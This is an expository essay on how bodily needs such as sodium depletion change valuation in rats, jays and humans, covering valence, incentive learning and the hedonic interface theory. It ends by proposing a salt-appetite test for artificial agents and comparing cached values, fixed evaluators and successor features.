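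Replay can spread a value quickly, but that value comes from past experience. If a rat with enough sodium replayed its encounters with the salt lever, the replay would only strengthen its aversion.

### From a first bite to a plan

Byrnes works through an example that starts from a single taste in his series on brain-like AI, in a chapter he last revised in January 2026. He ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, two years earlier and has wanted another ever since. The table covers the stages from before the first bite to the next one.

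| Moment | What he learns | Which signal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first bite | What the cake is, and perhaps that people say it is good | Visceral predictions stay mild |
| The first bite | Eating it causes strong bodily reactions | Innate circuits send corrections, and both visceral predictions and predicted valence rise for the thought of eating it |
| An idle thought of the cake, much later | Nothing new | Predicted valence is slightly positive |
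| Working out how to get one | Which steps would lead to a cake | Predicted valence rises as the plan becomes workable |
| The fork approaches his mouth | Nothing new, unless this cake is a surprise | Visceral predictions become strong, and he salivates |

Before the first bite, he might have sincerely believed that the cake would be delicious. This belief was part of his world model and had little effect on his visceral predictions, which change only when the innate circuits correct them.

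The bite makes the thought of eating the cake attractive. According to Byrnes, the phone call also becomes attractive because of something the brain learned very early in life. An idle thought of something good often leads to thinking about how to get it, then to a workable plan, and finally to the thing itself. Temporal-difference learning passes value back along this sequence, whatever the thing is. The brain therefore doesn't have to repeat the slow, stepwise learning for each new food. Once a food seems good, the whole sequence of thoughts about it becomes attractive at the same time, with later thoughts more attractive than earlier ones.

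The differences in valence also keep the planning going. Suppose an idle thought about the cake has a valence of 1, a workable plan 3, and a decision to carry it out 5. Each step towards the cake raises the valence, so the new thought tends to persist in place of the old one. If the bakery turns out to be closed, the plan's valence falls and another plan can replace it.

For this to work, the brain has to distinguish workable plans from daydreams. Byrnes used to give a more specific account of how it does this, until a reader, Eli Tyre, raised an objection. Tyre argued that vividly imagining the taste of cake probably activates the concept of eating cake far more than looking up a cash machine on a map to get money for eggs and milk to bake one, even though the second thought is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes now says only that the cortex must contain some signals that distinguish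 plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the valence predictor learns to use those signals. Fantasies keep some of their appeal because they occasionally turn into plans.

The revised account is plausible but depends heavily on these unspecified signals. If the cortex already marks some thoughts as workable plans, much of the difficulty of planning is in how it does so. Byrnes says he has no particularly rigorous model of this step.

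### Which predictions reach a distant goal?

Byrnes thinks that valence can reflect outcomes much further in the future than most visceral predictions do. He imagines someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, this person is spell-checking a cover letter. The task doesn't make their heart race, but the prospect of romance must give it some positive valence, or they would not be doing it.

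A modest difference at each step could produce a large difference over a whole plan. Suppose predicted valence keeps 90% of its strength across each step and a visceral prediction keeps 50%. Ten steps before the outcome, predicted valence would still have about 35% of its strength and the visceral prediction about 0.1%. Byrnes doubts that the brain discounts the future the way machine-learning systems do, so these numbers only illustrate how the gap could grow.

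Byrnes's main example is Dickinson's search for watermelon in Sicily the morning after Dickinson had been sick. Byrnes infers that the sickness had changed a visceral prediction of nausea but not yet the valence of a distant plan to eat watermelon. That valence changed only when Dickinson put some in his mouth and gagged. After that, he would no longer have started walking towards the stalls. The rats in the two-action chains likewise had to taste the sucrose again before they performed the first action less often.

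Byrnes's correction of January 2026 implies that at least some visceral predictions in humans can extend far ahead in time once the person has tasted the food again. One of his explanations is based on the signals that the nausea predictors receive. Some, such as smell signals that travel from the nose through the olfactory bulb to the amygdala, probably come only from real fruit, while others also occur when a person imagines it. The night's sickness might have linked nausea only to the first kind, and tasting the fruit the next day might then have linked nausea to the second.

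If that is right, Dickinson felt well on his way to the stalls because an imagined watermelon lacked the signals that his nausea predictors had learned to recognise, and the delay may not have mattered. A comment under the essay also suggests that a small predictor might be unable to recognise a complicated thought, or that it might use the world model's sense of time, so that the thought of buying salty crackers in two minutes produces more saliva than the thought of buying them in an hour. An experiment could separate these two possibilities by adding a long wait after a simple cue, which should weaken the prediction if time matters but not if complexity does. The watermelon story is one man's recollection of a single morning, which is not enough evidence to choose between them.

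Byrnes also thinks that rodents rely on valence alone for consequences more than a few seconds away, while visceral predictions play at least some part in the long-term plans of humans and probably other primates.

### What rats represent while they choose

An animal can evaluate an imagined outcome when choosing only if its brain represents that outcome before it acts. Rats seem to represent places ahead of them. A rat that reaches a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks down one arm and then the other. As it looks, its place cells can fire in sequences that represent locations farther along each arm in turn.

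Some of this activity is related to reward. *Remembering rewarding futures* cites recordings from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, in which replayed paths tended to lead to places with a reward, including places the rat had seen but never visited. Reward also made replay more frequent in CA3, which supplies much of CA1's input, but it did not favour the neurons that represent rewarded places. The paper proposes that CA3 simulates possible routes and CA1 selects the valuable ones. Replay could then influence dopamine, because neurons in the ventral tegmental area fire in coordination with it. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* reports that these neurons responded about 84 milliseconds after the burst in the hippocampus.

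An experiment with hunger and thirst makes it harder to treat replay as a sign of what a rat currently wants. Four rats ran a T-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other, and were short of food on some days and water on others. They tended to choose whichever they lacked, but their needs shifted hippocampal replay towards the other arm. The shift occurred in 13 of 15 changes from one need to the other, and was already present before the rats entered the maze that day. In a different maze task, what rats replayed before a choice was unrelated to the choice they then made.

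These results make more sense if much of replay stores or updates memories and only some of it guides the next action. Replay of the neglected arm, for example, might preserve the rat's memory of it until the rat needs it again. Work on humans also suggests that replay can help before a choice arises. According to Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people use replay during rest to combine what they learned at different times, which improves their later decisions.

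The recordings are good evidence of prediction but weaker evidence of valuation. A path that appears in the hippocampus may lead to something good, bad or merely memorable, and place cells alone do not show which. To demonstrate valuation, researchers would need a signal that follows the simulated outcome, changes with the animal's need and appears before the animal moves. A particularly good test would put salt at the end of one arm of a maze and use rats that need salt for the first time, because the rats in the T-maze had been hungry and thirsty many times.

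### Planning for a need that is not felt yet

In all the experiments described so far, the animals had the relevant need when they made their choice. People can also prepare for needs they don't have yet. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* gives the example of buying a week's groceries when not hungry. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, other animals can plan only for needs they currently feel. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) explains why psychologists treat preparing for a future need as a test of imagination. If an animal could experience a future situation in advance, the needs it would have in that situation should influence what it does now.

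*Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* points out that the main difficulty is making sure the animal does not already want the reward. In 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton addressed this in western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later, by using specific satiety, an animal's loss of interest in a food it has just eaten plenty of but not in other foods. Some jays ate their fill of one food before storing and of a different food before recovering their stores, so at recovery they would want the food that had not appealed to them when they were storing. The researchers reported that the jays came to favour storing the food they would want later.

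*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* recounts that Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis disputed this, arguing that the jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

Even if they had, they could have learned to do so without anticipating a need. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) describe how in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. A jay that wants a certain food and finds it in its store may remember putting it there, and this success makes it more likely to store that food again. By the second session the jays had already recovered food once, so they could have repeated what had worked. Storing the food would then have gained its value from the need the jay felt when recovering it.

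Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, found that another species could prepare for two different future needs even when a current desire conflicted with them. They argue that this answers criticisms of the earlier work, but Amodio and colleagues think that learning when the birds recover their stored food could also explain this result.

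It cannot explain another experiment, by Raby and colleagues, in which eight scrub-jays had only one opportunity to store food. On previous mornings the jays had found breakfast in one compartment but not in another, and the food was powdered so that they could not store it. One evening they unexpectedly received whole pieces of food. *Time in mind* reports that they stored an average of about 16.3 pieces in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other (p = 0.02). The jays may have been preparing for a hungry morning, or they may generally tend to store food where they have found little of it, which would spread their supplies more evenly.

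Amodio and colleagues designed a test to separate these explanations. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A compartment that had offered peanuts twice and macadamia nuts once was therefore due to offer macadamia nuts next. A jay that planned ahead should store peanuts there, but one that compensated for past shortages should store macadamia nuts. The nine jays did neither reliably, and their behaviour was best explained as spreading their stores evenly. A second experiment with eight of the jays, in which food was either present or absent, had the same result. This is only weak evidence against planning, because the jays had to detect two overlapping cycles before they could predict what each compartment would contain.

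Raby's result also failed to replicate in Canada jays, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*. But *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) suggests that the six birds in that experiment may have been too few.

Brea and colleagues built a simulated jay that doesn't imagine the future. It has separate hungers for different foods, a memory of what it stored where and when, and adjustable weights that determine how readily it stores each food in each place. When the bird returns for stored food, finding it in good condition strengthens the weight that led the bird to store it there, and finding it rotten or missing weakens that weight. The weights for a place also rise slowly when the bird is hungry there. This second rule can explain the breakfast experiment, because hunger in the compartment without breakfast would make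 the bird store food there more readily.

Brea and colleagues compared this model with the results of 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. With the original numbers of birds, the simulations reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests about half the time. With ten times as many birds, they reproduced 85–90% of the most significant ones. A rival model that replayed past events to plan ahead did no better. Brea and colleagues adjusted both models' settings separately for each experiment, which made the results easier to match, and a single group of settings could not account for the differences between experiments. Still, the comparison shows that the published results can be explained without assuming that a jay imagines being hungry. Clayton, who worked on this study, also took part in the original scrub-jay experiments.

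It is unclear how much the value of recovering food later matters to a jay when it stores the food. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* tested delays between 7 minutes and 49 hours and found no preference for places where the birds could recover their food sooner. Scrub-jays have a strong urge to store things, even stones, so much of their storing may not require an expected benefit.

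The evidence for planning is stronger in primates. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* cites studies of chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and squirrel monkeys as evidence that these animals anticipate future needs, though its author knew of no recordings of brain activity during tests of this ability.

Present needs may also interfere with human plans. Byrnes imagines phoning to order his cake for next week while he feels nauseous. He knows the nausea will have passed by then, but the call still feels slightly disgusting. In his account, the innate circuits receive a weak forecast of eating along with a signal of nausea, and they respond to the combination with negative valence. He might make the call anyway because the predicted valence of the cake outweighs the disgust. Or he might make it because he thinks of himself as a sensible person who plans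 ahead, which is a different thought with its own valence.

On this view, the innate circuits respond only to the body's present condition, so a future need can affect a plan only through what the animal has already learned. Someone who has come home hungry to an empty fridge can learn that it is worth shopping after lunch, even while full. But we should not expect a rat that has never lacked sodium to store salt for a future shortage, even if it knows where to find salt and would rush there as soon as the shortage began.

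## Does need reach goals only through felt pleasure?

Thirsty rats that had fallen ill after earning sugar water kept pressing the lever for it, and stopped only after they had tasted it again. Dickinson and Balleine argue in *Hedonics* that the second taste changed the rats' behaviour because it felt disgusting. In their view, an illness or a bodily need can change what an animal deliberately pursues only by changing how something feels to it. If they are right, experiments on lever pressing are evidence that rats are conscious.

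Dickinson and Balleine call this the hedonic interface theory. It starts from the question of why animals evolved to feel anything, since taste receptors and pain fibres could drive behaviour directly, with hormones and other signs of need strengthening or weakening the response. They find it unsatisfactory to say that feelings have no effect on behaviour, so they look for something that feelings do.

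### The theory step by step

1. Two kinds of process control behaviour. Reflexes and habits link a stimulus to a response and keep no record of what the response produces. Goal-directed action combines a belief about what an action produces with a desire for that outcome.
2. Bodily needs act directly on the reflexes. A rat short of sodium reacts positively to strong salt the very first time it tastes it.
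3. Needs do not act directly on desires. The goal system holds the value of each outcome in an abstract form that hormones and taste reflexes cannot change by themselves.
4. When an animal tastes something, the motor commands for its facial reactions also produce a conscious feeling, such as delight or disgust.
5. The animal is aware of the flavour at the same moment. Because the feeling and the flavour occur together in consciousness, the goal system gives the flavour a new value.
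6. The stored value then guides later choices, and the animal does not have to feel anything when it chooses.

Brain experiments support the first step. When experimenters temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex in rats whose lever pressing had become a habit, the rats again took the food's lower value into account, so they evidently still had the knowledge needed for goal-directed action. The third step rests on the incentive learning experiments, in which a change in hunger or thirst often didn't affect which action rats chose until they had tasted the food or drink in the new state.

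Dickinson and Balleine support the fourth and fifth steps mainly with drug experiments. In 1995 Balleine and colleagues let rats taste sugar water again after an illness, some of them while on ondansetron, which reduces nausea. These rats later pressed more for the sugar water than rats that had tasted it without the drug. Later research found that ondansetron reduces rats' disgust reactions to a sweet taste paired with illness but has no detectable effect on how much they drink. The goal's value therefore seems to depend on how the rats reacted to the taste, not just on having consumed it.

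A drug can also raise the value of a goal. Midazolam, a sedative, strengthens rats' positive reactions to tastes. Balleine and colleagues trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a tasty food, then let some of them eat it in another cage after an injection of midazolam. In a test without food, these rats pressed more than rats that had not eaten the food under the drug.

The sixth step distinguishes the theory from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. In that hypothesis, thinking about an option brings back some of the feeling that went with it. Giving rats ondansetron just before the test did not change how much they pressed. If they had avoided the lever because the thought of sugar water made them queasy, the drug should have made them press more.

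### Where does consciousness come in?

These experiments are good evidence that a taste reaction changes the value of a goal. But each drug presumably changed both the reaction and any feeling that came with it, so we cannot tell from the results which of the two changed the goal's value.

Dickinson and Balleine concede that evolution could have connected the two systems without consciousness. They compare the problem to one in an industrial plant, where a sensor that feels nothing converts the pressure in a vessel into a signal that a control program can use. They claim that evolution happened to use conscious feeling instead, through a process they call mysterious.

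Their reason comes largely from Dickinson's own experience with the watermelon. He remembers the nausea and believes he would have kept looking for watermelon on hot days if he had not felt the nausea or had not cared about it. His rats behaved as he did, so perhaps they felt something similar. The analogy has some force, but a person's impression of why they stopped wanting something is not strong evidence about the cause. Byrnes's valence signal would have the same effect, because it trains a prediction when the outcome arrives, and his account doesn't require the animal to feel the signal.

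The theory covers only how biological needs affect goals. Dickinson and Balleine accept that considerations other than pleasure can also change the stored value. Presumably a patient whose doctor prescribes salt tablets could want them without ever having enjoyed one.

### "Wanting" and unfelt "liking"

Berridge separates "wanting" from pleasure altogether. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make a food cue less attractive to rats but don't change their facial reactions to tastes. The salt lever experiment is stronger evidence for this separation, because a need made the lever attractive before the rats had experienced strong salt as pleasant.

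His second disagreement is about "liking", which he puts in quotation marks to mean a measurable reaction, whether or not the animal feels anything. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he argues that even people can have such reactions without feeling them. In one experiment, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water, although the dose was too low for them to notice any pleasure or arousal.

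The other experiment involved a bodily need, thirst. The researchers showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, and then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and would pay more after happy faces than after neutral ones, and angry faces had the opposite effect. People who were not thirsty showed no such effect. The thirsty people's ratings of their own mood did not change.

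Dickinson and Balleine could treat the choice of cocaine as a habit, since their theory allows habits to form without any feeling. To rule this out, researchers would have to reduce the drug's value and test whether people chose it less often before receiving it again. The drink experiment is harder to explain as habit, because deciding how much to pay looks like deliberate evaluation. Still, a rating of general mood might miss a brief feeling or one directed at the drink. The faces might also have changed how strongly the drink attracted people without giving it a new value as a goal.

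Both sides cite Sigmund Freud, who held that ideas can be unconscious but emotions cannot. Dickinson and Balleine say their theory agrees with him. Berridge replies that Freud gave no particular reason for treating emotions differently.

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for mapping fear circuits in rats, now defines emotion as a conscious feeling and considers what people say about their feelings the best evidence of it. He assumes that animals' defensive reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise, and doubts that science can settle the matter. Berridge calls this a double standard because nobody can be certain about another person's feelings either. That is a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but LeDoux could still say that speech is better evidence than a facial movement. The hedonic interface theory proposes a more complex sign of feeling than a facial movement,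 namely a change in what an animal chooses to pursue.

### Rats with only a brainstem

In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through rats' brains just above the brainstem, so that the forebrain could no longer influence the mouth and face. The rats still licked when given sugar and gaped when given bitter quinine, much as intact rats do. So if these movements proved that a rat feels pleasure or disgust, they would also prove that a brainstem disconnected from the forebrain can feel.

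We can't rule out that the brainstem alone can produce feeling. Neuroscientists disagree about whether consciousness depends on the cortex or on deeper structures, and Damasio thinks the circuits for feeling are ancient and lie largely below the cortex. But most people would find it easier to believe that the brainstem can produce the movements without any feeling. If it can, the same movements in an intact rat are weak evidence that it feels something.

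This result is compatible with the hedonic interface theory. The isolated brainstem would still issue the motor commands, but might lack whatever turns them into a feeling. If so, the theory implies that these rats could not learn the value of a goal by tasting it. Testing this prediction in them would not be useful, because the operation also disconnects the prefrontal cortex and striatum, which rats use to pursue goals.

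Berridge's view fits the result more easily, since he never treated the movements as proof of feeling. However, sodium depletion did not change disgust to "liking" for salt in similar rats without a working forebrain, so that change requires the forebrain. The lip-licking at the salt lever was therefore more than a fixed brainstem reflex, but forebrain circuits can presumably also work without producing a feeling.

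### One system for goals and another for cues?

Dickinson and Balleine regard their theory and Berridge's as complementary. They assign "wanting" to reflexes and habits, and "liking" to goals. In support, they cite a finding that a food cue increases lever pressing more as the pressing becomes habitual. Repeated doses of a drug that boosts dopamine likewise strengthen the effect of cues and speed up habit formation. They also think their theory fills a gap in Berridge's, which explains how "wanting" and "liking" can vary independently but not why animals have "liking" at all.

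Dayan and Berridge make a similar distinction. They suggest that a system for choosing actions may need a new taste of an outcome because it estimates the outcome's value from memories of how good it was, whereas a cue can gain value without such a memory. This would explain why the thirst experiments and the salt lever gave different results.

Dickinson and Balleine's division is not quite right. They describe the reflex system as having no representation of outcomes, but the reversal at the salt lever requires some part of that system to encode, in response to the cue, that salt is coming.

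Other cues behave more as Dickinson and Balleine would expect. Burke and colleagues' *Conditioned Reinforcement and the Role of Corticolimbic Circuits* describes rats that learned that a cue came before food. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food, and these rats ate less of it. Yet they worked for the cue about as hard as rats that still liked the food, and harder than for a control cue. The cue seems to have gained a general appeal that did not depend on the food's current value.

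So a cue can attract an animal in at least two ways, only one of which depends on the outcome's present value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily state such as salt appetite may act more directly on the circuits that revalue cues than a learned aversion does. With that amendment, the two theories make compatible predictions about what rats will do. They still disagree about whether the reaction that sets a goal's value has to be conscious.

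### What philosophers have made of it

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020) that Dickinson and Balleine's experiments are particularly good evidence of conscious feeling in rats, much better than some well-known studies of pain. One of his reasons is that a rat's aversion to the sugar water does not affect its choices at first, but its disgust does once it has tasted the water again. In people, a difference like this often separates what they are conscious of from what they are not.

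The contrast does show that information has become available to the system that chooses goals. But the contrast alone does not show whether the information has to be felt to become available, which is the question that came up with the pressure sensor.

In *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, Pober criticises a related argument by the philosopher Walter Veit that consciousness first evolved because animals needed a common currency for comparing different kinds of benefit and harm. Pober replies that unconscious affect and the brain's reward learning system also provide such a currency, so the need for one probably would not have produced feeling. This is partly consistent with the hedonic interface theory, in which animals need feeling only to set the values of their options, and then compare the stored values without feeling. But if unconscious affect could set the values, Pober's objection applies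 to that earlier stage too.

The theory has also been used in the debate over whether people are ever truly altruistic. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* distinguishes the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure from the claim that pleasure reinforces whatever they ultimately desire. The second claim fits Dickinson's theory and leaves room for altruism. A mother may have come to care about her child partly because caring felt good, but she ultimately wants the child to be well.

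In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a conscious state must do to count as feeling good or bad. He proposes that it must pick out something present or imagined and motivate the animal to treat it as good or bad, for instance by approaching it or learning to avoid it. More tentatively, he adds that the state should feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly.

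The disgust in the sugar water experiment would meet these conditions if it works as Dickinson and Balleine suppose. The salt lever is less clear, because we don't know whether the rats' attraction to it influenced a decision or simply triggered their approach. Butlin also discusses AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and uses a network to evaluate possible future positions. These evaluations affect which moves the program chooses, so they may meet the same conditions. Consciousness is a separate condition on his list, so meeting the others would not show that either the program or the rat feels anything.

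### Did the lever feel good to the rats?

The rats had never enjoyed strong salt, so a memory of felt pleasure cannot have made the salt lever attractive. This result doesn't refute the hedonic interface theory, because that theory is about goals and the rats may have approached the lever as a cue, not as a means of getting salt.

It also doesn't show that the rats felt nothing at the time. Dickinson and Balleine allow that thinking of an outcome can sometimes revive a feeling, which can then immediately change the outcome's value. If the lever brought the taste of salt to mind, and the need for sodium made that thought pleasant, the rats could have felt pleasure in strong salt for the first time before tasting it again. The lip-licking fits this explanation, though Robinson and Berridge observed it mostly near the end of the lever's presentations, when the rats had already approached.

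Researchers could test part of this by giving rats a drug that weakens "liking" reactions without affecting their movement or dopamine, just before the rats first encounter the lever while short of salt. If they still rushed to the lever, the attraction would not depend on "liking", and so probably not on any pleasure that comes with it. If they stayed away, we would know that "liking" mattered, but not whether the rats felt any pleasure.

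Experiments on people could help answer this, because people can report what they feel. Experimenters would change a person's bodily need, then give them an outcome in a form that produces a measurable "liking" reaction but no reported pleasure. Later, they would offer a choice between two actions, only one of which normally leads to that outcome, and withhold the outcome during the test. The hedonic interface theory predicts that the unfelt reaction would not change the choice. If the choice did change, and also depended on what each action produced, then a need could affect a person's goals without felt pleasure, and there would be much less reason to infer feeling from the same behaviour in a rat.

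## How can the same kind of valuation be built into artificial agents?

The salt experiment measured rats' behavior, so an experimenter can run a version of it on an artificial agent without first deciding whether the agent feels anything. The test would show whether an agent can pursue something the first time it needs it, even though its only past experience of that thing was bad.

### A salt test for agents

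Suppose a simulated agent in a small chamber has a sodium store whose level, h, runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). During training, h stays at 1. Sometimes a lever comes out of one wall, and if the agent is standing beside it, the agent gets a squirt of strong salt solution, which has a negative reward. Another lever delivers sugar in the same way, and a control lever delivers nothing. Once the agent reliably avoids the salt lever, the experimenter sets h to 0 for the first time and presents the levers again without salt or sugar. The agent passes the test if it goes to the salt lever the first time it reappears and treats the other levers as before.

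Robinson and Berridge's rats received the squirt wherever they stood. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences would then have no reason to approach the lever, because doing so would bring no extra salt, so in this design the squirt reaches only an agent beside the lever. Alternatively, the designer could build in a tendency to approach any cue with a positive value, which would be closer to Pavlovian behaviour in animals.

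The experimenter also has to place the agent beside the salt lever on some training trials. Otherwise the agent would soon stop going there and learn little about what the lever leads to. The experimenter should also train many copies from different random starting points, since a single copy could pass the test by chance.

### Why cached values fail

No one seems to have run this test, so what follows is reasoning about how three designs would behave. Suppose strong salt is worth −1 per unit when the store is full and +2 per unit when it is empty, and that after training the agent expects 0.9 units of salt from the lever.

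An agent that caches a single value for the lever has learned −0.9. Emptying the store doesn't change that value, so the agent still avoids the lever.

The designer could instead give the network that estimates values the sodium level as an extra input. In the simplest case, the lever's value is

V = a + bh

where a and b are weights that the agent learns. Since h is always 1 in training, the agent learns only that a + b should be −0.9. When h falls to 0, the lever's value is a, and training has not settled what a should be. Weights of a = −0.9 and b = 0 fit every training trial and make the depleted agent avoid the lever. Weights of a = 1.8 and b = −2.7 fit just as well and make it approach.

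The usual learning rule changes a and b by equal amounts on each trial, because h is 1. If both start at 0, both end at −0.45, and the depleted agent still avoids the lever. It would approach the lever only if a started more than 0.9 above b. A large neural network generalises in more complicated ways, but its training data would contain just as little about salt when the store is empty.

An agent that has often been hungry and thirsty could learn that refilling any low store is good, then apply this to sodium. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody gave it one. An agent trained only to estimate values or choose actions could therefore have learned that the lever leads to salt, but it would still have to guess how valuable salt is when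 its sodium store is empty.

### Why a fixed evaluator passes

A more dependable design borrows the arrangement that Byrnes proposes for the brain. A learned predictor forecasts the amount of salt, p, and a fixed formula combines it with the sodium level:

value = (2 − 3h) × p

The lever's value is −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 when the store is full. It changes to 2 × 0.9 = +1.8 when the store is empty, without any further learning.

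| Design | Value of the lever with a full store | Value when the store is first empty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | −0.9 | −0.9 | Fails |
| Cached value with the sodium level as an input | −0.9 | −0.45 if both weights start at 0, otherwise unpredictable | Passes only by lucky generalisation |
| Salt predictor with a fixed evaluator | −0.9 | +1.8 | Passes |

The fixed evaluator succeeds because its designer built in the rule that salt is good when sodium is low, as evolution presumably did for the rats. Passing the test would therefore show that the design can produce the behavior, but not that rats' brains work this way.

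Even this design can fail if the salt predictor also receives the sodium level as an input, because its output for an empty store would then be a guess, as the value network's was. Byrnes's account has the same problem, because its predictors receive bodily signals. Keeping the sodium level out of the predictor avoids the problem but prevents the agent from learning that some outcomes depend on its internal state.

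### The design as an algorithm

The whole agent could work as follows:

1. **Learn a world model.** Train a network to predict what the agent will observe next, given what it observes now and what it does. This step doesn't use reward.
2. **Train labelled predictors.** Give the agent a few built-in sensors, for example for salt, sweetness and damage. For each sensor, train a separate predictor to forecast its reading from the agent's present or imagined situation. The target is what the sensor registers, whether that is good or bad for the agent.
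3. **Fix the evaluator.** Write a formula that takes the forecasts and the present levels of the internal stores and returns a value. Learning never changes this formula.
4. **Plan.** For each possible action, use the world model to imagine what would follow, pass the imagined situations to the predictors, and pass their forecasts to the evaluator. Choose the action with the highest value.
5. **Act and correct.** Compare the result with the predictions, then update the world model and the predictors.

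When the agent's salt store is full, the planner compares a value of −0.9 for going to the salt lever with 0 for staying away, so the agent stays away. When the store is empty, the value of going rises to +1.8 while the value of staying away is still 0, so the agent goes.

The world model needs experience of things the agent doesn't currently want. An agent that explored only for reward would avoid salt, so it would know little about where to find it. One remedy is intrinsic motivation, a built-in incentive to explore, for example by seeking out surprising situations. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) treats the quality of the resulting world model as a way to compare such incentives.

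The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a similar architecture in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In this architecture, a fixed module called the intrinsic cost measures the agent's discomfort, such as pain or hunger, in its present situation or in one that the world model predicts. The agent tries to keep this cost low, so a high cost corresponds to a low value. A second module, the trainable critic, learns from stored experience to estimate future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to plan very far ahead, which would take too long.

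But the critic also brings back a form of caching. Suppose the planner looks three steps ahead. If the salt comes two steps after the lever, the intrinsic cost can evaluate the predicted salt together with the empty store, and the agent approaches. If the salt comes ten steps after the lever, the critic has to estimate its cost. The critic has learned about salt only when the store was full, so the agent would probably stay away. We would expect such an agent to behave like the rats in the two-action chains, which changed the action closest to the outcome but not the earlier one. This similarity does not show that rats have a critic of this kind.

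A fixed module also needs inputs that keep their meaning while the rest of the network learns. If the pattern of activity for salt drifted during training, the module might start to evaluate something else. The labelled predictors prevent this drift because their sensors keep correcting them.

### Reweighting what the agent has learned

A well-studied method in machine learning already separates predictions from preferences. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each event by a list of features, φ, such as how much food or water it provides. The reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight, w. The agent learns its successor features, ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect after an action. The value of the action is then

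Q = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

When the weights change, the agent can recalculate the value without relearning ψ. Barreto and colleagues mention hunger and thirst as natural reasons for the weights to change. The reward bases described earlier use much the same calculation.

Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, give the example of an agent choosing a route to work. One route has a length of 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. When the agent is late and not hungry, it gives length a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, so the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. On a hungry day the weight for food rises to 1, and the same route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = +2. The agent can revalue the route this way only because it kept track of the food even when it wasn't hungry.

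Another test of the method used a 10 × 10 grid containing ten objects, each either "coffee" or "food". The agent learned one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. The experimenters then made coffee good and food bad. At each step, the agent used the new weights to evaluate both policies and took the action with the highest value. It immediately collected coffee while avoiding food, although it had never learned to avoid anything. A comparison agent using Q-learning, a standard method for caching the values of actions, started badly because it had to learn the task, but eventually did better.

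This is probably the closest published result to the salt test, but it differs in two important ways. The value of food changed from good to bad, whereas the salt lever's changed from bad to good. The experimenters also supplied the new weights themselves, because the agent had no internal need to calculate them from. A fixed evaluator could calculate such weights by setting the weight on salt to 2 − 3h.

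The direction of the change matters because successor features depend on a policy. They describe what will happen if the agent takes an action and then follows that policy. If the agent has learned only to avoid the salt lever, then from across the chamber it expects almost no salt, since it expects to keep avoiding the lever. Giving salt a weight of +2 therefore adds almost no value. The agent would also need a policy that leads to the salt, perhaps learned from the trials on which the experimenter forced it to go there, or a planner that could work out a route there.

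Barreto, Dabney and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by relying on old policies after the weights change:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × distance + error)

Here φₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of the features, and the distance is between the new weights and the closest weights for which the agent has learned a policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, the salt level lies between 0 and 1, and the predictions are exact. Changing the weight from −1 to +2 gives a distance of 3, so the limit is 20 × 3 = 60. But an agent could collect a reward of at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 at a weight of +2, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. If the agent had already learned a policy for a weight of 1.9, the limit would be 2. The agent may still do well after a large change, as it did on the grid.

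Researchers now study this ability as zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines the aim as producing a good policy as soon as someone specifies a reward, without more learning or planning. An earlier paper, *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist*, compared several methods and found that the best one reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward, when it had a good store of past experience to learn from. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for an extra adaptation step after the new reward arrives, because the agent may not select its best available policy at first.

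These methods can still fail the salt test. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that new weights can describe a new reward only if the reward is a combination of features the agent has learned. An agent that recorded how unpleasant the squirt was, but not that it was salty, would have no weight on saltiness that it could change.

A shortage might also change the effects of the agent's actions, as when an agent short of sodium moves more slowly. In *Robust Successor Features* (2026), agents received the correct weights for a new task, but the environment also responded differently to their actions. Ordinary successor features then produced substantially larger errors in value than a version that represented this change. So an agent that correctly evaluates the outcomes it predicts can still choose badly if a need changes what its actions do.

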